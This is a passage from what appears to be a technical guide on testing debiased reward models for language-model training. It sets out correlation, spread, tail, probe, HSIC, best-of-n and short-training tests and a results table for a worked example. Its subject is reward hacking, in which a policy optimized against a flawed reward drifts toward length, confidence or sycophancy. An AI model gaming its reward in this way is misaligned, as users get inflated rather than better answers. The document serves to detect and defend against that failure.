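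The classification can also miss leftover dependence because it ignores the attribute that the correction targeted. A policy could keep drifting towards long responses and still count as a success if its quality improved and nothing else changed. Developers therefore also need to compare how often the attribute appears in responses from the optimized policy and the reference policy.

### Tests on a fixed set of responses

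It makes sense to start with tests that need little compute, since failing one can prevent a wasted training run. These tests can all use the same pool of responses, such as 64 per prompt from the reference policy.

The first test is to compute the correlation between reward and attribute within each prompt. Averaging these correlations over prompts, as in the re-test, can hide trends of opposite sign. For example, if the correlation between reward and length is +1 on a prompt asking for a proof and −1 on a prompt asking for a date, the average is zero. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but chance alone produces an average of about 0.10 with 64 responses per prompt, so only a clearly higher value is evidence of dependence. Neither average detects whether the spread of rewards changes with the attribute.

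The next test compares the spread and the upper tail of the reward at different attribute values, after subtracting each prompt's average reward. With 100 short and 100 long responses, the ratio of the two groups' reward standard deviations has a standard error of about 10 percent, so a twofold difference is easy to see. For the tail, the test measures how often the attribute occurs among the top 10 percent and the top 1 percent of rewards. It can miss faults too rare to appear in the pool and, for a numerical attribute, trends within a bin.

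Freshly trained probes can find patterns that these summaries miss. The probe should predict the attribute from the score and the prompt, not from the full hidden vector. Akbari and colleagues point out that some erasure methods protect against only one class of predictor, so developers should try several kinds, such as logistic regression, a neural network, a support vector machine and nearest neighbors. Even the best probe can miss dependence that appears only among rare high rewards.

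A permutation test based on HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, does not require training a classifier. For a reward, the test should compute HSIC separately for each prompt, add up the results, and shuffle the attribute values only within prompts. Pooling the prompts first would miss the dependence in the example with proofs and dates.

Failing to reject independence is only weak evidence for it when the sample is small, as the tests of Simai and colleagues' erased representations showed. Rare extreme scores limit the test further. Suppose half of responses are long, and every response scores 0 except for 2 percent of the long ones, which have extreme scores. If m extreme scores appear, a random shuffle puts them all in the same length group with a probability of about 2/2ᵐ. The test therefore cannot reject at the 5 percent level until m is at least 6, which takes about 600 responses.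 If only one long response in a million had an extreme score, it would take at least 12 million.

### Tests under optimization

Best-of-n at increasing n shows how the attribute's frequency responds to stronger selection. One pool of N responses per prompt is enough for every n up to N. The response ranked k-th from the bottom wins in a share

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

of all possible sets of n responses, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these shares over the long responses gives the expected frequency of long responses.

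Testing at only one n can be misleading. If a developer lowers every long response's reward by 1 in the unequal-spread example, the share of long responses is 0.41 at n = 2 but 0.84 at n = 64. A test at n = 2 alone would suggest that the reward now favors short responses. The re-test of the two length corrections used only n = 64, so it cannot show such reversals.

Best-of-n also applies only moderate optimization. Without ties, its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 nats at n = 64. In the unequal-spread example, the optimal policy at t = 2 has a divergence of 8.7 nats, and best-of-n would need n ≈ 16,000 to match that.

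A short training run can go further and produce responses the reference policy almost never writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two reference policies from different model families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend reporting the standard deviation of the reward before and after the correction, because a smaller scale weakens optimization. The judge of true quality should not share the reward's criteria, or it may repeat the same errors.

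Developers should then repeat the dependence tests on the new policy's responses, because training can bring the correlation back. It also makes sense to train at several strengths, including one above the intended level, because a weak run may stop before the problem appears. Using several random seeds helps too, since the loss of accuracy varied widely between runs in the length-penalty experiment.

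Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a partial correction if quality falls. If some partial correction gives better quality than no correction, the full one was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed useful information, and reducing its strength will not help.

### The sequence applied to unequal spreads

The table applies each test to the unequal-spread example, in which half of the reference policy's responses are long. The last column shows which steps are published advice for debiased rewards and which are inferred from the mathematics of optimization or from research on concept erasure.

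| Test | Result | Detects the problem? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation | 0 | No | Published advice |
| Spread | Standard deviations of 1 and 2 | Yes | Inference |
| Upper tail | Long responses are 86% of the top tenth and 99.9% of the top hundredth | Yes | Inference |
| Linear probe on the score | 50% accuracy | No | Inference |
| Best nonlinear probe on the score | 66% accuracy | Yes | Inference |
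| HSIC permutation test with 200 responses to one prompt | True HSIC of 0.012; the estimate would average 0.0014 under independence | Yes | Inference |
| Best-of-2 | 50% long | No | Published advice for best-of-n, with no set n |
| Best-of-n at rising n | 59%, 84% and 98% long at n = 4, 16 and 64 | Yes | Inference |
| Training at t = 0.3 | 53% long | Not reliably with 1,000 responses per policy | Published advice for a short run |
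| Training at t = 1 | 82% long, and a correlation of 0.53 between reward and length | Yes | Published advice; the choice of strength is inference |
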